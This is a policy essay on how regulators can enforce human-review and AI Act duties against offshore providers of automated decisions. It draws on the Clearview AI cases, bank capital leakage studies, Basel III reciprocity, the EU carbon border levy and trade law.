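The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people. A victory for Clearview on the issue of foreign governments would matter little to firms that sell to employers or lenders, but a narrower definition of monitoring could matter more, for example to a foreign company that builds profiles of job candidates from public web pages.

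If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was proportionate. The ICO imposed the fine more than four years ago, and even if it wins, it would still have to find a way to collect.

The order to delete data may worry Clearview more than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company told the court such an order could end its business. One likely reason is that Clearview cannot easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to UK residents, so it might have to delete far more than the order requires.

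### Directors and prosecutors

A regulator that cannot collect a fine from a company can pursue the people who run it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's management personally liable. According to Biometric Update, the regulator said directors are liable if they know that the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it, and fail to do so.

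Repeated fines make knowledge easier to prove, because after several of them a director can hardly be unaware of the regulators' view. But a director can know that regulators object without knowing that they are right. From October 2023 until October 2025, Clearview's directors could point to a British tribunal that had agreed with them on jurisdiction. That defence is weaker in the EU, where the company never contested the decisions.

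Personal liability can reach a director's European property and make it risky for them to work or do business in Europe. It does not reach a director who keeps all their assets in the United States and stays there. A company can also appoint someone with no ties to Europe, although investors may not like the choice.

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. According to noyb, a successful case could lead to prison, and prosecutors could use procedures that work across the EU. Executives might then have to avoid other EU countries as well as Austria.

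A private group can only ask prosecutors to act, however, and they must prove an offence to a higher standard than a regulator must meet to impose a fine. Extradition from the United States seems unlikely, since it normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Other member states may have no equivalent offence. The threat of prosecution is greatest for executives who want to visit Europe, and it does not remove any photographs from Clearview's database.

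### Customers and representatives

Regulators have much more power over customers in their own country than over a foreign provider. Sweden's data protection authority penalised the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using the service could expect heavy fines. These customers have offices, budgets and managers in the regulator's jurisdiction, so the regulator can act against them without having to find the provider.

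This can cut off a provider's sales in a country, but it does little to a company that sells elsewhere. Clearview says it serves only agencies outside Britain and the EU. Its British customers made 721 searches, all during a trial that ended in March 2020. All Clearview needs from Europe is photographs, which it can copy from the internet without having customers there.

Regulators can also reach a foreign company by making it appoint a representative inside the territory, as the GDPR already requires of many firms with no EU office. Austria ordered Clearview to name one in 2023 (EDPB, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, 2023), and the Dutch authority later treated the missing representative as a separate violation (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). But a company that ignores a €20 million fine can ignore this duty too, so the requirement works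 on firms that want to comply, or at least to look respectable to customers.

The AI Act uses both methods. Its Article 22 (unrelated to the GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions) requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available on the market there. The representative must check that the provider has prepared the technical documents and completed the required assessment. It must also keep those documents for ten years and give authorities information on request, including any logs the provider controls. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities.

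A representative thus gives an authority an address, a file and possibly an early warning, but it does not pay the provider's fine. The Act lets authorities fine a representative for neglecting its own duties, but a representative may be a small consultancy with few assets and dozens of foreign clients. If it resigns, the authority must again deal with a company abroad.

Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, which is usually the domestic customer. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, keep its logs, follow the provider's instructions and cooperate with authorities. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU register and may not use it if it is not.

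A private employer has no matching duty to check the register or to confirm that a foreign provider has appointed a representative. The Act requires an importer to check for a representative, but an importer is a company that puts a foreign provider's system on the EU market, and an employer that buys online for its own use probably is not one. Lawmakers could close this gap with little burden on employers, since looking up a name takes minutes.

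### A small firm that sells hiring decisions

Suppose a firm of ten people outside the EU sells automated hiring decisions to 40 EU employers for €50,000 a year each. The employers upload applications, and the firm's software returns a list of whom to interview and whom to reject. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, they will apply to the firm because the employers use its output in the EU.

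A fine would hardly deter the provider, even if an authority could collect it. For a small company, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is 3% of turnover, which here is €60,000, while complying with the Act could cost €400,000 at the upper estimate used earlier.

Prosecuting the firm's directors would probably not be worth the trouble. They may have no property in Europe, and prosecutors who must choose between cases are unlikely to start with a ten-person company. The possibility of prosecution might still deter a founder who hopes to open a Berlin office or sell the business to a European buyer.

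The duty to appoint a representative may not apply. Article 22 of the AI Act covers a provider that makes its *system* available on the EU market, but this firm keeps the software on its own servers and sells only decisions. It could argue that the rule on outputs brings it under the Act but not under Article 22. An authority could reply that employers who upload files and receive rankings are using the system, wherever it runs. That reply is convincing if employers log in and set the criteria themselves, but weaker if they email a folder of CVs and get back a list.

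The employers are the best target for enforcement. They are the firm's only customers, and losing eight of them for a year would cost it €400,000 in revenue, as much as the upper estimate of the cost of compliance. An employer that counts as the deployer also has to appoint people who can oversee the system. They cannot do that with only a list of names, so the employer would need explanations, logs and a way to override results, and it could refuse to buy the system without them. The offshore firm would then have to build what the Act requires to keep its customers, even though no regulator had contacted it.

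How well this works depends on each employer's incentives. If the offshore service costs €10,000 a year less than a compliant one, and an employer sees a 5% chance of a fine in any year, the fine has to exceed €200,000 to outweigh the saving. Authorities would also have to find 40 employers instead of one provider, though a few well-publicised penalties might persuade the rest to comply.

The offshore firm's best way to avoid enforcement is to call itself a recruitment agency and promise "five good candidates" without mentioning software. An employer that leaves the method to the agency may not be a deployer under the European Commission's reading of the term. Article 26 would then apply only to the offshore firm, as both provider and deployer, and authorities would again be fining a company they cannot reach.

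The GDPR limits this escape. The employer decides why it collects applicants' data, so it remains responsible for that data when it hires a contractor. If the contractor's software rejects people and nobody at the employer looks at their files, the employer may have made a solely automated decision under the GDPR without knowing it. Applicants can also complain about the employer because they know its name, but they may never find out that a firm abroad rejected them.

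## British bank capital rules and the size of a leak

An offshore provider that ignores its fines weakens an oversight mandate only to the extent that customers move to it. No published study appears to have estimated how much activity would move in response to an oversight mandate for AI. Yew and colleagues catalogue ways around the AI Act but do not measure how much firms use them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres could push computing into lower-tax states or countries, and argues that coordination would reduce this leakage. It does not estimate the leakage that a human review requirement would cause.

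Economists have measured leakage in banking, where lenders must regularly report how much they lend and to whom. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI decisions that no human reviews.

### Two sets of rules in one market

A bank funds its loans with deposits, other borrowing and its shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. Capital absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Leaving aside adjustments for risk, a bank with £10 of capital and a 10% requirement can lend £100. If the regulator raises the requirement to 11% and the bank finds no new capital, it can lend only about £91.

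In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–09, most countries set the same minimum capital requirement, 8%, for all their banks. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) instead set a separate minimum for each bank, from 8% to 23%. Its requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. But a foreign bank could also lend through a branch, which was legally part of the parent bank and followed the capital rules of the parent's home country. Two lenders could therefore compete for the same British customer under different capital rules.

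Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, treated this as a natural experiment, a situation that resembles a controlled trial but wasn't designed as one. They used confidential quarterly data from 1998 to 2007 on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. They studied lending to non-financial businesses and excluded household lending, partly because banks often moved mortgages off their balance sheets.

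If the FSA had raised a bank's capital requirement because its loans were going bad, the bank might have cut its lending anyway. The researchers argue that the FSA set requirements mostly by looking at management, systems and reporting. They also found that changes in a bank's write-offs, the loans it had given up on collecting, did not predict changes in its requirement. To allow for weaker demand for loans, they tracked employment in 14 sectors and weighted it by how much each bank lent to each sector.

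On average, raising a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point lowered its lending growth by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The study found no significant link between the requirements and the amount of capital banks held, so the banks seem to have met the higher ratios mainly by adjusting their assets.

### How much the branches replaced

The researchers then compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same sectors. They used only the part of those banks' lending that could be explained by changes in capital requirements. Otherwise, lending that a branch gained through better service would have looked like a leak.

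When higher requirements led regulated banks to cut lending by 1%, the branches increased theirs by about 3%. But the average branch lent only £630 million, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Adjusting for the size and number of the two kinds of lender gives

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

so the branches offset about a third of the fall in lending. The researchers ran six versions of the analysis, which give between 30% and 36% by the same calculation, before allowing for statistical error.

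They regard a third as a lower bound, because businesses could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds and shares. A follow-up study, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014), found no evidence of leakage through bonds and shares.

However, the original study may overstate how much a general rise in requirements would reduce lending. A bank that faces a stricter rule alone is at a disadvantage against other regulated banks too, so it may cut lending more than it would if they all faced the same rule. The researchers reply that the FSA's changes tended to coincide, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

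The sample also included no recession, and most banks in Britain were foreign branches. A country with few foreign branches could have had a much smaller leak. The researchers warn against treating their result as a definitive measure for other countries or for Britain's future.

The figure is even less reliable as a forecast for AI. The branches already had offices, staff and customers in Britain, and a lender often needs local knowledge to judge a small business. An offshore hiring service may need little more than the applications, so employers could switch to it more easily. But they may be reluctant to send applicants' data to an unfamiliar company abroad.

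### Why other estimates differ

Spain's experience suggests that leakage depends on the state of the economy. In 2000, Spain began requiring banks to set money aside in good years for future loan losses. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) found that banks facing larger requirements cut credit to the same company by more than other banks did. But three quarters later, it found no fall in the total credit that companies received, because they had found other lenders.

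During the crisis after 2008, Spanish companies could not replace the credit they lost, and their employment and chances of survival suffered. In good times they replaced nearly all their lost credit, but this is not strictly a leakage rate of 100%, because they could turn to less affected banks as well as to lenders outside the rule. The difference between the two periods still suggests that leakage depends on other suppliers having room to grow. An oversight mandate might leak little in its first year if few offshore providers exist, and much more once they have expanded.

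*Banking on Nonbanks* (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger estimate, based on 963 banking groups in 27 countries between 2005 and 2023. Many of these groups own lenders that take no deposits, such as investment banks and broker-dealers, which often face lighter rules. When regulators tightened limits on bank lending, the groups' banks lent less and their other subsidiaries lent more. The increase offset more than half of the fall on average, mainly because of American groups.

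That result covers only syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly, usually to large companies. It also mostly concerns rules that bind a bank but not its sister companies. When regulators instead tightened capital rules, the non-bank subsidiaries cut their lending relative to the banks. Albuquerque and colleagues attribute this to capital rules that apply to the whole group, which therefore gains nothing by moving a loan between subsidiaries.

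The British follow-up study supports the same conclusion. Some foreign banks had both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch in Britain. When the FSA raised the subsidiary's requirement, the group's own branch responded about twice as strongly as unrelated branches. The group's branch could keep the customer, transfer the loan cheaply and learn about the FSA's decision early.

An oversight mandate that covers a lender but not its sister company would probably leak in the same way. Applying the duty to the whole corporate group would help but would not stop the leak completely, because unrelated British branches also took business from regulated banks.

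Leakage also depends on the design of the rule. *Regulatory arbitrage in action* (Reinhardt and Sowerbutts, 2015) examined more than 1,000 regulatory actions in 68 countries. It found that residents borrowed more from foreign banks after their country tightened its capital rules. It found no such increase after a country tightened lending standards, for example by limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value. Capital rules apply to particular banks, whereas a mortgage limit usually applies to every lender that sells mortgages in the country.

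Like the mortgage limit, the AI Act's rule on outputs used in the Union applies wherever the provider is based. But the comparison holds only if someone enforces the rule. A foreign bank generally needs some legal presence or permission in a country to sell mortgages there, whereas Clearview needed neither to copy Europeans' photographs.

### A leakage rate for human review

The same calculation works for a review mandate. Let C be the fall in unreviewed decisions at covered firms because of the mandate, and let O be the resulting rise in unreviewed decisions elsewhere. The leakage rate and the net effect are

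L = O ÷ C

net cut = C − O = C × (1 − L)

Suppose that covered firms report 400,000 fewer unreviewed decisions a year and firms outside the mandate make 120,000 more. Leakage is then 30%, and the mandate has reduced unreviewed decisions by a net 280,000.

If a quarter of the reported fall is token review, then in 100,000 cases an employee clicked "approve" without reading anything, and the real fall at covered firms is 300,000. The 120,000 decisions elsewhere would then equal 40% of the real fall, and the net cut would be only 180,000.

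Relabelling and relocation compound because the relocated decisions are subtracted from a real gain that token review has already reduced. Token review leaves 75% of the mandate's reported effect, and relocation leaves 60% of that, or 45% in all. If 70% of the reported reviews were token, the real fall would be 120,000 and relocation would cancel all of it, although the official figures would still show a net cut of 280,000.

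A regulator that stops token review may drive some firms to relocate. Suppose it ends token review completely, but half of the 100,000 decisions move outside the mandate and only the other half get a real review.

| Invented figures | As reported | With token review | After a crackdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real fall at covered firms** | 400,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| **Rise elsewhere** | 120,000 | 120,000 | 170,000 |
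| **Leakage rate** | 30% | 40% | 42.5% |
| **Net cut** | 280,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |

The crackdown raises the leakage rate but gives 50,000 more people a real review. A regulator that judged itself only by the leakage rate would wrongly call the crackdown a failure.

O is hard to measure because activity outside a mandate can grow for other reasons. If 40,000 of the 120,000 extra decisions would have happened anyway, the reported leakage falls from 30% to 20%. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation raises a similar question about private credit, which has grown rapidly while American banks have faced stricter rules. Some of that growth may be lending that moved from the banks, and some may be new. Coverage gaps, such as the self-funded health plans that cover 71% of insured American workers, do not count as leakage either.

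To estimate leakage from an AI mandate, researchers would need counts of decisions and real reviews inside and outside its scope, before and after it began. American states' mandates start on different dates, which could provide a comparison, but firms there don't have to publish the counts.

### How a leak can undo the mandate

If the covered firms in the example make two million decisions a year, the 120,000 they lose are 6% of their business. Their managers can name the competitors that took it and show a minister the lost sales. The people who gained from the mandate are much harder to organise, because few of them know that a reviewer changed their result.

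The government may respond by exempting small firms or narrowing the trigger. The exempt firms can then undercut those still covered, which strengthens the covered firms' case for an exemption.

Leakage also makes the mandate harder for the next government to defend. If compliance costs firms €2 million a year and the mandate works fully, each of its 400,000 real reviews costs €5. With the token review and relocation in the example, only 180,000 people benefit, at about €11 each. Critics can fairly call that poor value, even if their own companies helped cause the leak.

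Countries may also loosen their rules to attract business. Houston, Lin and Ma's *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012) found strong evidence that banks moved funds to markets with fewer regulations, and warned of a possible "race to the bottom".

None of the oversight mandates in the earlier sections has clearly gone through this whole sequence. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, so companies could not have lost business by complying with it. But firms can use the prospect of leakage as an argument before any has happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from OpenAI that companies will use "regulatory arbitrage" and develop AI wherever the rules are lightest. Yew and colleagues quote a similar prediction by Konstantinos Komaitis that burdensome British rules would push the hosting of online platforms abroad.

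Such predictions may be right, but companies that would save money under weaker rules have an interest in making them, and a government without its own figures will find them hard to answer. Publishing a leakage rate would help protect a mandate if the rate were low and give the government early warning if it were high.

A mandate is harder to avoid when customers cannot easily leave the jurisdiction. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that consumers are unlikely to move out of the EU because of AI rules. A manufacturer could move a factory to avoid the rules on software that manages workers, but only very large compliance costs would justify the expense. If a law does not cover imports, customers can also avoid it by staying where they are and buying from abroad.

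Digital services are easier to move than factories. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) makes this point about initial coin offerings, in which companies raised money by selling digital tokens online. Since buyers could be anywhere, a seller worried about American enforcement might be able to move to Europe at little cost. Automated hiring decisions are probably closer to tokens than to factories, since an employer can stay in Lyon and buy its rankings from another continent.

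Leakage is also less of a threat if reviews cost firms little, or catch enough mistakes to pay for themselves. Few firms then meet the escape condition, and those that stay have little reason to lobby against the mandate. Firms that have already paid to comply might ask the government to extend the mandate to their competitors rather than repeal it, especially if the government can enforce it against those competitors.

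Some mandates can achieve their purpose despite a leak. As Reinhardt and Sowerbutts point out, a capital rule meant to make domestic banks safer still works if customers borrow from foreign banks instead, but a rule meant to reduce borrowing does not. Similarly, a mandate could make one insurer's denials more accurate even if some of its customers switched to an insurer outside the rule, but it would not achieve the wider aim of guaranteeing every patient a review.

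### Reciprocity under Basel III

Bank regulators knew about this problem before the British estimate appeared. In 2011 Paul Tucker, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that tightening requirements in one country would have less effect if lenders elsewhere were free to "step into the gap". To remedy this, regulators included reciprocity in Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the financial crisis.

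The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement that a country can raise when credit is growing dangerously fast and lower in a downturn. Under reciprocity, when a country activates its buffer, regulators elsewhere must apply the same rate to their own banks' lending there, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans and other assets, adjusted for risk).

Suppose Sweden sets a buffer of 2% and Germany sets none. A German bank has 40% of its relevant lending in Sweden and the rest at home. Its buffer is the weighted average of the two rates:

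0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0% = 0.8%

If the German bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €800 million of extra capital. The German regulator enforces this whether the bank lends through a Swedish branch or directly from Frankfurt, so the Swedish buffer no longer gives the bank an advantage over its Swedish competitors.

Reciprocity was practical largely because each regulator deals only with banks it already supervises. Sweden's regulator doesn't have to inspect a bank in Frankfurt or collect a fine there, whereas the Dutch authority would have to do so with Clearview in the United States.

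Regulators also had a common unit, because a buffer is a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, which every country in the system already measured under the Basel rules. The Financial Stability Board (2010), an international body that monitors the financial system, notes that the guidance for the buffer includes a common calculation to inform decisions across countries. The guidance was also meant to help banks anticipate those decisions.

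Banks must disclose the location of the private-sector lending used to calculate their buffer, according to *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a page from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee that writes the Basel rules. This lets regulators and investors see how much of a bank's lending falls under each country's rate. The rules phased in the buffer between 2016 and the end of 2018, which gave banks time to build up capital.

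The 2.5% limit probably made the agreement easier to accept, because it restricts the costs one country can impose on another's banks. A country may set a higher buffer, but other countries can choose whether to match the excess. Under the Basel guidance quoted on VoxEU, the home regulator may also demand a larger buffer than the host country does if it thinks the host's is too low.

A home regulator also benefits from enforcing the foreign buffer. If Swedish borrowers default, a German bank that lent to them loses money, and German depositors and taxpayers may suffer. Extra capital protects those depositors and taxpayers as well as the Swedish economy.

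Reciprocity does not close every gap. Basel III makes it mandatory only for the general buffer. If a country sets a buffer for a single sector, such as home loans, other countries match it voluntarily. The BIS guidance recommends a small number of target sectors, chosen to make voluntary matching easier. Bank buffers also do not apply to independent investment funds that lend to the same companies.

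Aiyar and colleagues expected capital requirements to have a stronger effect once reciprocity closed the leak through branches. But their data end in 2007, so they support the case for reciprocity but cannot show how well it has worked.

Copying the arrangement for human review would be harder. Suppose a French bank buys credit decisions from a contractor in India. Under reciprocity, an Indian regulator would check that the contractor's staff had properly reviewed decisions about French applicants. The Indian regulator would pay for checks that almost entirely benefit people in France. Both countries would also have to accept a definition of proper review, which can't be expressed as a percentage because it depends on whether an employee had enough time, information and authority to change a decision.

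Britain and the EU would be more plausible partners because their data protection laws are still similar and many companies operate in both markets. Each regulator could agree to inspect the human reviews that firms in its territory carry out on decisions about people in the other's. They could begin by requiring firms to report how many automated decisions they make about people in each country, how many of those a person reviews, and how many the reviewer changes. Banks already report their lending by country, and similar figures for automated decisions would let researchers estimate a leakage rate for human review.

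## The EU carbon border levy and border measures for automated decisions

Basel III reciprocity works because bank regulators agree to apply each other's rules to their own banks. The EU could not count on other governments to impose its carbon price on their steelmakers, so it charges importers instead. Its carbon levy is a border measure, meaning a condition, charge or ban that applies when a foreign product, service or output enters the home market.

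### How the carbon levy works

European factories and power stations need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker that has to buy permits has higher costs than a rival in a country with a low carbon price or none. If customers switch to the rival, some of the emissions move abroad instead of disappearing, which economists call carbon leakage. The EU used to limit this by giving heavy industry many of its permits free. It is now gradually replacing the free permits with the levy, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM).

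The levy covers selected goods in six sectors: cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. After a transitional phase from 2023 to 2025, it has applied in full since 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. The procedure has four steps, which Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, sets out:

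1. By 30 September each year, the importer declares the quantity of goods it imported in the previous calendar year and the emissions from making them.
2. It subtracts an adjustment for the free permits that EU producers still receive.
3. It subtracts any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad.
4. It surrenders one certificate for each remaining tonne of carbon dioxide.

The price of a certificate follows the price at the EU's own permit auctions. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 in the second, according to *CBAM Certificates*, a page from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency.

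Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose also that the adjustment for free permits is 1,300 tonnes, and that the producer paid €7,500 in carbon charges at home, equal to 100 certificates at €75 each. The importer then needs 600 certificates, which cost €45,000. After free permits end in 2034, the same shipment would require 1,900 certificates, which would cost €142,500.

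No importer has paid the levy yet. Certificate sales open on 1 February 2027, and the first declarations, for goods imported in 2026, are due in September 2027.

Importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad from the levy. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, lists Turkey, China, India, South Korea and Britain among the countries whose schemes count. The deduction covers only what the producer effectively paid, after free permits, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier has to confirm the payment unless the importer uses a default figure from the Commission.

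Exporters can also reduce the levy without reducing their country's emissions. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a report from the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that the levy on Chinese goods would be €1,385 million a year from 2034 if their emissions matched the national average. If China sent Europe only its cleanest products, the levy would fall by 78%, to €303 million. This would be easy for flat steel, because the levy covers only 0.8% of Chinese production and the dirtier steel could go to other customers.

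Importers can also avoid the levy by importing a finished part instead of the steel inside it. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to extend the levy to 417 such products from 2028. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal also gives the Commission more ways to act against abusive practices and allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". Both institutions must still formally adopt the deal.

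### Predicted and observed leakage

Economists calculate carbon leakage the same way as the leakage rate for human review, but with emissions instead of unreviewed decisions. Most estimates come from models that simulate trade with and without a carbon price.

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Leakage averaged 14% without a border adjustment and 6% with one. Typical estimates ranged from 5% to 25% without an adjustment and from −5% to 15% with one. A negative figure means that emissions also fell outside the area covered by the policy. After controlling for the models' other assumptions, they found that border adjustment reduced leakage by 6 percentage points.

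A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found a higher average. Estimates from 25 modelling studies ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%, and border adjustment lowered leakage by about 8 percentage points. The models therefore give fairly consistent estimates of how much border adjustment reduces leakage, but not of how much leakage occurs. An 8-point reduction is more than half of a 14% leakage rate but less than a third of a 27% rate.

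A border levy cannot stop all carbon leakage. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries may burn more. A charge on imports also does not help a European steelmaker that loses customers in Brazil.

Researchers studying carbon prices already in force have found less leakage through trade than the models predict. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of trade in goods and found no statistically significant effect. But most of this research covers years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a full carbon price.

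Across four studies, companies facing a carbon price invested significantly more in places without one, although one of the studies found that the overall effect was small. Chinese companies did this under regional trial schemes with an average price of only $5 a tonne. An oversight mandate might cause similar leakage, with firms putting their next processing centre abroad even though no loss of business is visible in the first years.

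### Checking a review from a distance

Clean steel looks the same as dirty steel, so the carbon levy also depends on records. But those records have to agree with physical facts. A given amount of coal contains a known amount of carbon, and a verifier can compare a plant's declared emissions with its fuel bills and output.

The records of a human review are much easier to invent. A log may show that an employee opened a loan file at 10:02 and clicked "confirm" at 10:07, but not whether she read it. Reviews also have no common unit like the tonne.

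Cloud companies could supply some independent evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making these companies record keepers and verifiers for the most powerful AI systems, because they can already see roughly what kind of work a customer runs and how much computing it uses. An auditor might use such data to catch a provider that hides half its decisions, although a credit model may use too little computing to be noticeable. The data would not show whether a person reviewed any of the decisions. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme.

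Regulators could copy the levy's use of default values, which importers may use when they lack verified data. For human review, the natural default is to assume that nobody reviewed a decision unless the provider proves otherwise. But Neder calculates that a company exporting less than about 550 tonnes of flat steel in 2026 may pay less by accepting the default than by documenting its real emissions. A small provider of automated decisions might likewise accept the default and skip the reviews.

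In one respect, a border measure can protect human review more easily than it can protect the climate. Carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so sending clean steel to Europe and dirty steel elsewhere defeats the levy's purpose. An oversight mandate is usually meant to protect people in the home country, so a European mandate still achieves its purpose if a foreign provider reviews its European files properly and no others.

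### Four possible border measures

The AI Act already applies to some imported decisions through its rule on outputs, its requirement for an authorised representative and its duties on domestic customers. A government that wanted a stronger border measure could choose from at least four designs.

| Design | What someone must verify | Who bears the cost | How firms could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
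| **Market-access condition:** customers may use foreign decisions only if an auditor has checked the provider's review logs | Whether the reviews were real | The provider, which passes some of it on to customers | Token review with convincing logs |
| **Charge equal to the review cost avoided** | How many decisions the customer imported, how many a person reviewed, and what a review costs | The importing customer, which may pass it on to applicants | Undercounting decisions, or token review |
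| **Ban on public purchasing** of unreviewed decisions | Whether suppliers and their subcontractors review decisions | Public bodies, through fewer bids and higher prices | Selling through a reseller that hides the source |
| **Mutual recognition** among states with similar mandates | Whether the other state's law is similar and its regulator enforces it | Regulators in each state, and firms through their home rules | Moving to the most lenient member |

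The charge is the border measure most like the carbon levy, but it is the least suited to human review. A climate policy can accept payment for a tonne of carbon because a cut in emissions is equally useful whichever factory makes it. A rejected borrower gains nothing when the lender pays €3 instead of reviewing her case. The charge would also let foreign providers pay to avoid a duty that domestic firms have to perform. A government could spend the money on its own reviewers, but they would need the applicant's file and the power to change the decision.

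The purchasing ban is the easiest to enforce because a public body can refuse to sign or renew a contract. It could protect people who apply for benefits or school places, but not those who apply to private lenders or employers.

### An imported credit decision

Suppose a country requires a person to review every rejected loan application, which is more than EU law currently requires. A lender in that country buys decisions on 100,000 applications a year from a contractor in India, whose software rejects 30,000. At the earlier figure of €3 per review, a domestic firm would spend €90,000 reviewing the rejections. Suppose lower wages reduce the contractor's cost to €0.75 per review, or €22,500 for all 30,000. The contractor reviews only 10,000 of them and saves €15,000.

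Under a market-access condition, an auditor could test the contractor without visiting India. The auditor would write 200 realistic applications that the software will reject because of an obvious mistake, such as a missing zero in the applicant's income, and the lender would mix them with the real ones. If attentive reviewers notice half of such mistakes, they should catch about 100, and they would catch fewer than 80 in only about one test in 500. A contractor that reviews only a third of its rejections would catch about 33 and clearly fail.

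The contractor might learn to recognise test files, so the auditor would have to keep changing them. The lender shouldn't write the test files itself, because it benefits from cheap decisions and might prefer not to know how the contractor makes them.

A government that imposes a charge has to decide whose review costs to base it on. At the contractor's €0.75 per review, the charge on 20,000 unreviewed rejections would be €15,000, exactly what the contractor saved. At the domestic €3, it would be €60,000, which would also cancel the contractor's wage advantage. That advantage has nothing to do with skipping reviews, so the higher charge would be hard to distinguish from a tariff. Either charge would require the same test files, because the contractor's logs might show 30,000 reviews.

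A ban on public purchasing would not affect this private lender. Mutual recognition with India would face the same obstacles as Basel-style reciprocity. If the contractor were in London instead, the home regulator might trust a British inspection, but British law usually requires human intervention only on request. The regulator could follow the carbon levy's rule on foreign carbon prices and give credit only for reviews that took place. If 2,000 applicants had requested and received a review, the other 28,000 rejections would still need one.

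The market-access condition with test files seems the best of the four for private lending. It gives applicants the review itself, and the regulator can enforce it against a lender within its own territory. It would cost more for hiring decisions, where reviewers disagree more and obvious mistakes are harder to define.

### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a treaty of the World Trade Organization, applies to services whether people or software provide them. A country must open its market to foreign suppliers and treat them no less favourably than domestic ones (national treatment) only in sectors it has listed. Many countries have listed data processing but are more cautious about financial services from abroad. A dispute over imported credit decisions might therefore begin with whether they count as data processing or as financial services.

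A mandate is easiest to defend if it requires the same review of domestic and foreign decisions. It could still breach national treatment if domestic firms mostly used people to make decisions and foreign firms mostly used software, because the burden would fall mainly on foreign firms. A charge or an audit that applied only to imports would be riskier. An outright ban on automated decisions might count as a quota of zero, which the market-access rules forbid in listed sectors.

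A country that breaches these duties can rely on the treaty's exceptions. They cover measures necessary to protect public morals, maintain public order or enforce privacy laws, as long as the measures do not discriminate unjustifiably or disguise a trade restriction. Necessity is difficult to prove because the other side can propose a less restrictive alternative. For example, it could challenge a ban on automated insurance refusals by pointing to Germany, which has allowed them if the insurer offers human review. This reasoning favours oversight mandates over bans, but also review on request over review of every case.

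Digital trade agreements add further limits. The 2020 agreement between the EU and Britain bars each side, with exceptions, from requiring companies to keep data on its territory or hand over source code. A border measure that relies on logs and test files should comply with such rules more easily than one that requires access to the software.

### American retaliation

The United States could still retaliate against a measure that complies with the GATS. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows the government to impose tariffs when it decides that another country's policy unfairly burdens American commerce, including services and investment.

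President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital rules. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that American lawmakers asked him in July to investigate two EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

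The European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July. The next day Trump said he would immediately open a Section 301 investigation and expected to impose high tariffs. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

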